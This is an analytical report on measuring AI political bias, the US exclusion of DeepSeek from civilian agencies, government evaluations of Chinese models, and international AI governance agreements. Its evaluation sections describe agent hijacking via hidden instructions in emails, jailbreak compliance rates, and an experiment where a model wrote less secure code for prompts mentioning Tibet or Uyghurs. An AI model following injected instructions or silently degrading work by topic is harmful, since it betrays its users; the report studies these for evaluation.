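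*Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (Chen, 2025) describes a Stanford study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models. Both Republicans and Democrats thought that all the models leaned left. Their agreement is stronger evidence than a complaint from one party, but the ratings still depend on where raters believe the centre lies. Chen also cites a German study that used an online voting guide to compare models' answers with the positions of political parties. It too found a left-leaning bias, which was stronger when the questions were in German.

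Chen used software to score 1,800 answers from six models. The formula is

bias = 0.45 × *P*/√2 + 0.25 × (1 − *T*) + 0.25 × |*S*| + 0.05 × (1 − *O*)

*P* is the distance from the centre of a political map with a left–right axis and a libertarian–authoritarian axis, and the maximum value of *P* is √2. *T* measures how closely the answer keeps to the question, *S* runs from −1 for a very negative tone to 1 for a very positive one, and *O* measures objectivity. Chen weighted each part by how important it seemed.

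These choices can decide which of two answers is rated more biased. For example, an accurate account of a massacre may be almost politically neutral (*P*/√2 = 0.1) but very negative in tone (*S* = −0.9), while another answer calmly promotes one party (*P*/√2 = 0.5, *S* = 0). If *T* and *O* are 0.9 for both, the accurate account is rated more biased, scoring 0.30 against 0.26 for the partisan answer. Moving half the weight on tone to political position reverses the order, with scores of 0.20 and 0.32.

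Another problem is that the bias score leaves out refusals, so a model could improve its score by declining the questions on which it would look most partisan. DeepSeek Chat answered only 12.7% of Chen's questions, but because its refusals did not count, its average of 0.26 was close to the 0.24 of Claude Opus, which answered every question.

Even a perfect test would need a definition of neutrality. Neutrality could mean the midpoint between the main parties, the average view of the public, equal treatment of opposing requests, or agreement with the best evidence. On climate change, a model that followed the evidence would contradict some Republican politicians, while one that stayed halfway between the parties would fail the order's demand for scientific accuracy. The midpoint also differs between countries. Universal public health insurance is a partisan cause in the United States but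 has support across the main parties in Britain, so the same answer about it could count as biased in one country and neutral in the other.

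## The exclusion of DeepSeek from US federal agencies

In 2026 the US government excluded the Chinese company DeepSeek from its civilian agencies, under the same 2018 Act that supports the Pentagon's remaining designation of Anthropic. The grounds that Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes from the order all concern data and security. The exclusion could nonetheless look like a rejection of Chinese values, because DeepSeek's models refuse or reframe many questions about Chinese politics.

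### What the order requires

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 with a release date of 24 July 2026. The public learned of it three months later, when a notice appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 20 October. (Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, dates the order to 26 June, but EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) also gives 24 July.)

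Under the 2018 Act, a council of federal officials reviews a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for itself, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies, as Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains. The Act does not single out China, and its first public order kept the Swiss-based cybersecurity company Acronis out of the intelligence agencies (PilieroMazza, *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*).

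A US order requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove their products from agency systems. The order does not apply to national security systems, where a December 2025 law already restricted DeepSeek. According to the Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), American businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

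The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". An agency therefore can't keep a DeepSeek model just because an American company hosts it on American servers. The wording may also cover products built on the versions of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on the output of its own R1 model and published. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that such products are hard to track.

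An agency can request an exception in writing within 60 days of the order's issue. The request needs a "compelling justification", such as harm to a mission-critical function, and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, decides whether to grant it. If the 60 days ran from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the notice appeared.

### The stated grounds

Most of the reasons Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin gave concern DeepSeek's own service. The company's servers are in China, where the law gives the government wide access to private companies' data. Users give DeepSeek personal information when they create an account, and prompts from federal employees could reveal what their agency is doing. Mullin also cited research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

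None of these problems arises when an agency downloads the weights and runs them on its own computers. The only reason for exclusion quoted in Bot Mutiny that still applies is that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

The lack of a political ground may reflect the law more than officials' priorities. The Act defines supply chain risk in terms such as sabotage, data extraction and manipulation of how a product works, and a slanted account of the Tiananmen killings fits that definition poorly. New York State, which was not using that law, cited censorship as well as privacy when it banned DeepSeek from government devices, according to *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* (Farrell, 2026). South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 over data collection and possible leaks. Governments have therefore treated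 political slant as an additional reason to exclude DeepSeek, but they have also excluded it without citing slant.

The choice of company also suggests that values weren't the deciding reason. Johnson notes that the order names no other Chinese developer, although the makers of Kimi and Qwen work under the same content rules. They are subject to the same data laws too, so being under Chinese jurisdiction can't have been enough for exclusion either. The council reviews suppliers individually, which may explain why it acted only on DeepSeek. Bills in Georgia and Kansas would have kept other Chinese models off state devices as well, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

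China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised to defend Chinese companies. Johnson observes that some of Mullin's privacy concerns could apply to American models too. But if the order was meant mainly to protect American companies from competition, it would have achieved little, because it left the whole private market open to DeepSeek.

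### The Center's evaluations of Chinese models

A year earlier, in September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, as the AI Action Plan directed. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results. The table adds three later NIST reports: *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* and *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

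| Models and date of report | Capability | Resistance to attack | Communist Party narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than V3.1 | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely to be hijacked, and complied with 94% of jailbroken malicious requests against 8% for American models | Four times as many as American models |
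| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Slightly better than V3.1 | Not reported | About 26% of talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About 8 months behind the best American models | Not reported | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months before it | No successful hijacking with public attacks | Not reported |

The capability gap between DeepSeek and American models in 2025 depended on the task. DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 89.0% on a broad knowledge exam, close to Claude Opus 4's 90.2%, but 54.8% against 66.7% on repairing real software. Capability is a weak reason for a ban, since an agency can decline to buy a poor model, but it affects how much agencies give up under one. They now give up more. In the 2025 evaluation, an American model matched DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost, whereas the newer V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable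 American model on five of seven tests.

The security results on hijacking matter more to a government office than those on jailbreaking. A hijacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's request. In the Center's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model complies when it should refuse, which few federal employees are likely to try at work.

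GLM-5.2 shows that Chinese models need not have weak security. The Center tried 31 public hijacking attacks on it, and none succeeded. The model also withstood more rounds of automated attack than other open-weight models, but fewer than closed American models. Its safeguards against misuse were mixed. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but never refused during ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. NIST and the UK AI Security Institute jointly evaluated Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop such work either.

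In the 2026 tests of security and safeguards, the Center ran the Chinese weights on its own servers without extra filters but left the American companies' filters on. The results are useful to a buyer because an agency would probably receive the models in those forms, but they may overstate the difference between the Chinese and American models themselves.

### How the Center scored political narratives

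The political test in September 2025 used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*. The evaluators checked the answers for Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points that they considered inaccurate or misleading. NIST later defined the result as a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of talking points that a model's answer agrees with. For example, if one answer agreed with one of four talking points and the next agreed with none, the score would be 12.5%, the average of 25% and 0%.

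"Four times as many" can sound worse than the underlying rates. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that V3.1's rate was 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for American models. The pattern persisted when the weights ran locally, without the filters in DeepSeek's app. Kimi's figures of 26% and 7% come from a larger set of questions, so readers can't compare them with V3.1's.

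Like Chen's measure of partisan bias, this score does not seem to penalise refusals, because a model that refuses to answer has not agreed with any talking point. The test is also one-sided because it has no matching list of American official claims, so an American model can do badly only by repeating Chinese ones. The evaluators who decided which claims were misleading work for a government that treats China as a rival, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI".

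Outside evidence supports part of the result. The Center found that R1-0528 was the most censored Chinese model it had tested, and China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) found, using data from the non-profit SpeechMap, that it was the most strictly controlled DeepSeek release to that date. R1-0528 was also the most secure of the three DeepSeek models the Center tested. A model can therefore become more resistant to attack while its political restrictions tighten, so a buyer can't judge one from the other.

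### Whether political training can make code less secure

Political training might still damage security in a narrower way, by making a model work worse when an ordinary task mentions a sensitive subject. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, published an experiment on this in November 2025. It ran the open weights of DeepSeek-R1 itself, asked the model to write programs, and varied irrelevant details about who would use them or where.

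R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt contained no sensitive details. When the prompt placed an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%. In another test, R1 wrote an app for a Uyghur community group without proper login checks, which left users' data exposed. A similar request for a football fan club did not produce such serious flaws. R1 also refused 45% of requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a full answer in its written reasoning.

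CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that training R1 to follow the party's line had taught the model negative associations with certain words, which affected unrelated work. Other researchers had already shown that narrow training can have broad effects, when models trained only to write insecure code became hostile in ordinary conversation.

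CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* found a comparable effect in answers about politics outside China. When asked about subjects such as opposition parties or ethnic minorities in another country, DeepSeek switched to official Chinese positions in about a quarter of its answers and Kimi in about a third. This makes it more plausible that the effect is a side effect of political training, although answers about minorities are much closer to the subject of that training than computer programs are.

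The training data could also explain the result. If good code that mentions Tibet or Uyghurs is scarcer on the web, those words might lead a model to draw on worse examples, even if nobody had trained it with a political aim.

The increase for Tibet could also be due to chance. CrowdStrike combined 50 tasks with 121 versions of the prompt and ran each combination five times, which gives 250 programs per version. The increase is therefore about 20 extra vulnerable programs. In a single comparison, a gap that large would occur by chance roughly 3% of the time, but with 120 comparisons a few such gaps are likely even if the words have no effect. The increase for Tibet was close to the largest that CrowdStrike reported, so a repeat of the experiment might well find a smaller one.

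The experiment justifies testing for this kind of defect, but it does not establish that political training caused the defect. A stronger test would compare the same model before and after political fine-tuning, on tasks that differ only in the place named.

### Which concerns a country-neutral test could catch

The case against DeepSeek combines three concerns that need different tests. Changing the server or retraining the model removes only some of them. Perplexity's R1 1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek-R1, is an example.

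| Concern | Test that could apply to any country's model | Original R1 on American servers | R1 1776 on American servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data reaching a foreign state | Inspect where prompts go and which governments can demand them | Removed if the host sends nothing to DeepSeek | Removed on the same condition |
| Security weaknesses | Run the same attacks and coding tasks on every model | Those in the weights remain | May remain, because the retraining had another aim |
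| Political slant | Ask matching questions about several countries | Remains | Greatly reduced |

Inspectors cannot learn where a chatbot's data goes by questioning it, because its answers may be identical whichever server produces them. They have to examine the network and the law that applies to the host. Every government could adopt the same rule, such as requiring official data to stay on servers under its own jurisdiction. China could then exclude American services on the same terms as the United States excludes Chinese ones.

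Security is the easiest concern to test without regard to nationality. The Center already runs the same attacks on American and Chinese models, and NIST lists an agreement to help the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, evaluate AI before agencies buy it. But a general security test could miss a flaw that appears only when a prompt contains certain words. CrowdStrike knew which words to try because it knew what Chinese censors restrict. A neutral version of its test would vary the customer's country, religion and politics in the prompts for every model, including American ones.

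A neutral test of slant can't start from one government's talking points. *Model Audit* compares answers in Chinese and English, as Waight and colleagues did, but gives American and Chinese models the same 828 prompts about six nations. This treats the developers alike but measures only the difference between languages, so a model whose answers favored one government equally in both would appear neutral.

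### What remains after retraining

Perplexity released R1 1776 in February 2025. Its experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, and the company collected some 40,000 prompts on them in several languages, with factual answers for further training. In Perplexity's own test of more than 1,000 questions, the model rarely censored its answers, and it kept R1's performance in mathematics and reasoning.

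In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Can Rager and colleagues tested a smaller model of R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 altered to remove Chinese political restrictions. They found that refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's position returned when they compressed the model, as companies often do to save memory. An agency that wanted a model without these restrictions would therefore have to test the exact version it planned to run.

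Retraining also doesn't guarantee security. Perplexity trained R1 1776 to answer political questions, not to resist hijacking. CrowdStrike's experiment used the original R1, so it doesn't show whether the retraining would have improved the code R1 wrote for Tibet. NIST notes that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

The order appears to cover R1 1776, because Perplexity developed it from a DeepSeek model. An agency that ran this model on its own servers would send no prompts to China, and most of the political censorship would be gone, but the agency would still need an exception. Neither data transfer nor political slant can justify that part of the ban. The remaining concern is a hidden flaw in the weights that testing and retraining might miss. The government made a similar argument about future versions of Claude, and both arguments depend on how far it trusts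 the developer.

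## Treaties and declarations on AI values

The United States excluded DeepSeek under its own law and based on its own assessment. Governments have also tried to agree on how AI should treat people. The OECD and the Council of Europe wrote their texts for states that profess democratic values, while the United Nations needs wording that both Denmark and China will accept. In July 2026 China founded its own AI organisation, which any state may join.

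### The OECD principles

In May 2019 the OECD adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI. All 36 OECD members at the time signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019). The standard contains five "values-based" principles and five recommendations to governments (OECD, 2019). Under the principles, AI should benefit society, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent, work safely and have identifiable people accountable for it. The standard is not legally binding, and a government can respond with a law, a code of conduct or a strategy paper.

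The definition of an AI system has probably had more practical effect than any of the principles. The European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use it in their rules or guidance, according to the OECD. A shared definition means that laws with little else in common apply to roughly the same systems.

Authoritarian governments have accepted much of the OECD's wording. According to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the leaders of the G20, which includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD text in June 2019. The G20 version kept the statement that those who develop and run AI should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". China could endorse this without changing its policy, because democracy and the rule of law are also among its core socialist values,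 and neither the OECD nor the G20 has a body that decides what the words require.

### What the Council of Europe convention requires

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. It expelled Russia in 2022. In September 2024 it opened for signature the first AI treaty that would bind parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024).

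On human rights, each party must take measures to ensure that AI is used consistently with its obligations under international and domestic law. On democracy, it must seek to protect people's ability to form opinions freely and to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and independent courts. Its duties on the rule of law include providing remedies. For example, if a welfare office used AI to stop someone's benefits, that person should be able to get enough information to contest the decision and have an authority to complain to.

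Further articles cover dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. Parties must assess the risks of AI systems throughout their use and, where appropriate, require tests before release. Each party must also have an independent oversight body and report to the other parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The treaty creates no court, so parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

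Much of the convention's wording leaves governments room to decide what is enough. Several duties apply only "as appropriate", and the article on democracy requires only that measures "seek to" achieve their aim. Each party must consider whether to ban uses of AI that it regards as incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but the convention itself does not ban any particular use.

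China would still find the convention difficult to sign. The Communist Party rejects the separation of powers, and a chatbot that must present the official account of 1989 is hard to reconcile with a duty to protect the free formation of opinions. China could not sign today in any case, because only Council of Europe members, the European Union and the other states that took part in the drafting may do so. Once the treaty is in force, any other state will need an invitation approved unanimously by the parties. The preamble describes admitting such states as cooperation with those that "share the same values".

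Negotiators of the Council of Europe's AI convention softened a passage aimed at authoritarian governments. One option in the December 2023 draft condemned the "documented and ongoing" use of AI "by some States for repressive purposes", often with tools from private companies. The final preamble opposes repressive use, including unlawful surveillance and censorship, but omits the references to states already doing this and the companies that supply them.

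### Private companies and national security

The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party may either apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice by the time it ratifies.

Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces this compromise through the published drafts. The first drafts covered both public and private actors and gave individuals specific rights, such as the right to have a human review a decision. The July 2023 draft dropped direct regulation of companies and most of these rights. Critics have blamed the United States for diluting the text, but the negotiating positions are confidential, so it is hard to establish which government asked for what. Stoyanova also doubts that general wording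 necessarily creates weak duties, because courts can interpret the treaty in light of existing human rights law.

The convention's official explanatory report allows the "other appropriate measures" to include voluntary ones. A government could therefore ratify the convention and rely partly on companies' promises, such as OpenAI's rules for country versions of ChatGPT. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies. The European Union will do so through its AI Act, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

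Under a broader exemption, parties need not apply the convention to AI activities that protect their national security interests, although such activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence.

The facial recognition that police used at the protest in Cardiff would fall under the convention as ordinary policing, and the state would have to provide independent oversight and a way to complain. If an intelligence agency ran the same software on the same crowd to protect national security, the state would still have its existing human rights obligations but would not have to apply the convention's own safeguards. The two uses that Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, are largely in these exempt areas.

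### One ratification so far

The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories in late October 2026. Fifteen are Council of Europe members, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Ukraine. The others are the European Union, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the European Union has ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

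The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The European Union's ratification counts towards the five, but the EU is not a member state, so four more are needed, including at least three from members. Even if all four arrived in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until 1 April 2027, because there is a waiting period of at least three months.

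The United States signed the treaty under President Biden and is unlikely to ratify it soon. In February 2026 the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the Trump administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Shared values have therefore not been enough to get all the states that wrote the treaty to commit to it.

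### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. All 193 member countries at the time accepted it, including China and Russia. The United States was not a member then. It rejoined in 2023 but has given notice that it will leave again at the end of 2026.

The Recommendation states that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes", which is more specific than anything in the Council of Europe's convention. Social scoring usually means rating people on their general behaviour and treating them better or worse accordingly. Western commentators often associate it with China, so China's agreement looks like a major concession.

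But the UNESCO Recommendation is not binding and defines neither "social scoring" nor "mass surveillance". China's social credit system consists mostly of blacklists and records about companies and people who disobey court orders, and it has never given every citizen a single national score. The government can therefore deny that it practises social scoring, but mass surveillance is harder to deny. In 2019 Human Rights Watch described a police system in Xinjiang that gathered data on ordinary residents and flagged some of them for investigation. China accepted the UNESCO text two years later.

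Even democracies do not agree on what mass surveillance means. In May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's bulk interception of communications had lacked adequate safeguards, but it did not rule out the practice itself. A British official could describe a reformed version of the programme as lawful intelligence work, while a privacy campaigner could call it mass surveillance. UNESCO asks governments to report on what they have done, but it cannot settle that dispute.

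### Two General Assembly resolutions

In 2024 the United States and China each led a resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly, which includes every UN member state. The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote. China co-sponsored the American resolution in March, and the United States supported the Chinese one in July. Both cover only civilian AI, and neither is binding.

The American text is about "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. It calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law. The rule is strict, but no one can enforce it, and each government judges its own systems. China co-sponsored the text while using its filing system to examine chatbots for political content.

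The Chinese text focuses on capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries get the skills, data and computing power to develop and use AI. It also calls for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment. China can cite that phrase against American limits on advanced chip sales, while the United States can argue that its limits protect security and do not discriminate.

The resolutions show that the two governments can support the same wording, including on human rights. They are weaker evidence of a common standard, because neither government had to change a law or a product afterwards.

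### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies with modest powers, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* lists their purposes as promoting sustainable development and narrowing digital divides.

American opposition became visible in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Tunisia abstained, as did Ukraine, which objected to the expert Russia had nominated. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted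 in favour, along with Russia and China. The United States was therefore opposed to nearly every other country that voted, and the split had little to do with whether countries were democratic or authoritarian.

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, and its first full report is due in 2027. According to the United Nations (2026), the panel found that AI's abilities are growing faster than governments can adapt. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, said that scientists cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The report makes no policy recommendations because its co-chairs thought these would politicise the evidence (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

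This restraint makes the report easier for different governments to use, but the subject is still political. One of the report's seven areas is human rights, information and democracy, and a government that accepts an estimate of how fast AI agents are improving may still reject a finding about its own censorship.

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Despite its objections, the United States took part at working level and stressed economic growth and AI adoption. Tanner and colleagues report that in consultations before the meeting, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

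The result was a summary by the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, which commits no government to anything. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out four areas in which the co-chairs saw views converging:

- AI has great promise, which governments should weigh against its risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, so poorer countries need investment and support.
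- Everyone must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The summary calls for governments to consider human rights, whereas the Council of Europe's convention would oblige them to take measures to protect those rights. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed six products that were more concrete, including a framework for evaluating frontier AI and guidelines for public agencies. By its estimate, they would take two sessions. The next session is in New York in May 2027, and the Assembly has not yet approved any after that.

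The first session gave many developing countries a place in discussions they had mostly watched from outside. Participants in a later meeting, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, saw it as these governments' first real chance to influence global AI governance, though some found the discussion abstract. The *Civil Society Read Out Report* from the Global Network Initiative, a group that works on human rights online, described the session as a welcome beginning but called for the next one to be more inclusive and more firmly based on rights.

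### China's initiatives in their own terms

China presents its AI diplomacy as a defence of equality between states. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, states that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or "social system". It calls on companies that supply AI abroad to respect the customer country's sovereignty and obey its laws. It opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's affairs, and forming groups along ideological lines to hold other countries back.

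At a conference in July 2025, China published a plan that describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind", as translated in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the conference. China and 28 other countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres in attendance. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and a "people-centered principle".

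Eight more countries joined soon afterwards. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists all 37 members, with 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean and three in Europe. A council of members makes decisions and a secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. The organisation plans to train people, match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support the UN's work.

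Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai the day after the signing. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he called for open-source technology and for laws, monitoring and emergency systems that keep AI "always under human control". He opposed "overstretching the national security concept", the same complaint his foreign ministry later made about the DeepSeek order. He said that over five years China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars, and help 30 countries use a Chinese AI system for weather warnings.

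Xi also said in the speech that AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations, and that "We must shape the values of AI with humanity's common values". He did not define these values or mention human rights. In Chinese diplomacy, "common values" has had a fixed meaning since Xi's 2015 address to the UN: peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom. China's official position is that all peoples share these values but each country may realise them in its own way.

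### Whether the initiatives spread illiberal rules

Critics fear that China's partners will take on its methods of political control along with its technology. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 accused Chinese companies of trying to influence international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. SESEC notes that most WAICO members have limited technical capabilities, and leaves open whether the organisation will be pluralist or will lead its members to adopt standards set by China.

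The principle of sovereignty is part of this concern. If each state alone decides what AI may say and do on its territory, other states have no standing to object when a government uses AI to watch its opponents. The principle protects existing repression but does not require any country to introduce it. As SESEC and the foreign ministry describe it, the WAICO agreement does not require members to adopt China's content rules.

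China's political restrictions on AI are more likely to spread through the models themselves than through agreements between governments. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought that China had helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomatic promises. A ministry that builds a public chatbot on one of these models may also import the political restrictions in the model's weights. CEIAS found that these restrictions can affect answers about countries other than China. This can happen without any agreement between governments, but WAICO membership could make it more common by making Chinese models the easiest to obtain.

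Supporters of WAICO reply that developing countries had little say in the alternatives. No African state has signed the Council of Europe's convention, and a newcomer would need every party's consent to join, while WAICO is open to all. Speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the largest bloc of developing countries at the UN, Uruguay's delegate asked in February for frameworks that guarantee developing countries' "fair inclusion" in AI governance. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from Tsinghua University's CISS in Beijing, makes a similar case for WAICO, emphasising the greater voice it gives the Global South.

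They also have practical reasons. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that advanced chips and AI capabilities are concentrated in the United States and China. The UN panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Access to American models can also be uncertain. Tanner and colleagues report that countries in Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing chip and mineral supplies, sought reassurance after the US government held up the release of one of Anthropic's models. For a country with neither chips nor a leading model, an offer of training and open weights may matter more than the supplier's views on free speech.

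WAICO's members include Belarus, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar and Russia, which have good reason to prefer rules that leave domestic repression alone. But three large democracies, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, are also founding members. Some members also belong to groups with quite different aims. Brazil accepted the OECD principles in 2019, Kazakhstan has joined Pax Silica, and Georgia signed the Council of Europe's convention in 2024 before signing WAICO's agreement in July 2026 (Fudan University, 2026). Joining WAICO is therefore poor evidence that a government accepts Chinese political values.

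It is also too early to judge the organisation by its work. Participants in the discussion described by Tanner and colleagues called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and thought it had few African members, which the list of 13 contradicts. Better evidence would be which models, training materials and technical rules members adopt over the next few years, and whether members can change them.

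### "Human-centred" in three texts

Almost every text on AI includes a promise to put people at the centre, but the phrase can support quite different policies. In the 2019 OECD principles, "human-centred values" appeared in the heading of the principle on the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. There, the people at the centre are individuals with freedom, privacy and autonomy. At the Geneva Dialogue, the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) similarly described a "human-centric" approach based on international human rights law and the dignity, rights and freedoms of individuals.

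The WAICO agreement's "people-centered principle" comes from a different political tradition. China's 2023 initiative explains the idea in terms of the well-being of humanity, the security of society and the "rights and interests of humanity". Here "the people" can mean a collective. Under the Communist Party's constitution, the Party represents the fundamental interests of the great majority of the Chinese people, so it can decide what a people-centred system should do. Other members need not accept that theory. Brazil's government could interpret the principle much as the European Union does, and Cuba's as China does.

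The American-led UN resolution of March 2024 has to accommodate both meanings of "human-centric". It describes trustworthy AI as "human-centric" and, in the same passage, as fully respecting human rights and international law. This favours the individual reading, but no body exists to interpret the resolution. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights provides the strongest legal protection for free expression and peaceful assembly. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

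If a chatbot refuses to help someone organise a lawful petition against a polluting factory, a critic could use the OECD text to argue that the refusal puts the state's convenience above a person's freedom. A government could use the WAICO text to defend the refusal as protecting social stability, and therefore the people as a whole. Both sides could also cite the UN resolution.

The phrase still rules some things out. A chatbot that manipulates lonely users to keep them talking is not human-centred under either reading, and China and California both regulate companion chatbots. Xi and European officials can also agree that people should control AI systems. The two readings differ when an individual wants something that the state considers harmful to the public, as in most of the experiments on political refusal.

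### Many members or precise duties

The texts differ in how many states accept them, how specific they are and whether they bind anyone.

| Text | Participants | Legal force | One of its more specific demands | Check on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 2019 | 42 states at adoption | Not binding | Respect human rights and democratic values | OECD reviews of policy |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | 193 states at adoption | Not binding | No social scoring or mass surveillance | States' own reports |
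| American-led UN resolution, 2024 | All UN members, without a vote | Not binding | Stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law | None |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | 20 states and the European Union signed; only the latter has ratified | Binding on parties once in force | Give people the information to contest decisions | National oversight and reports to other parties |
| WAICO agreement, 2026 | 37 states | Treaty that founds an organisation | Cooperate on skills and access to AI | Council of members |

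The table shows that UNESCO's 193 members accepted a clear prohibition of mass surveillance, while the much smaller group behind the Council of Europe's convention did not name a single forbidden use. This runs against the usual expectation that a larger membership leads to vaguer wording. Governments accept stronger wording when it cannot bind them. The convention's drafters knew that courts and other parties might hold them to the text, so they used general language and exempted national security.

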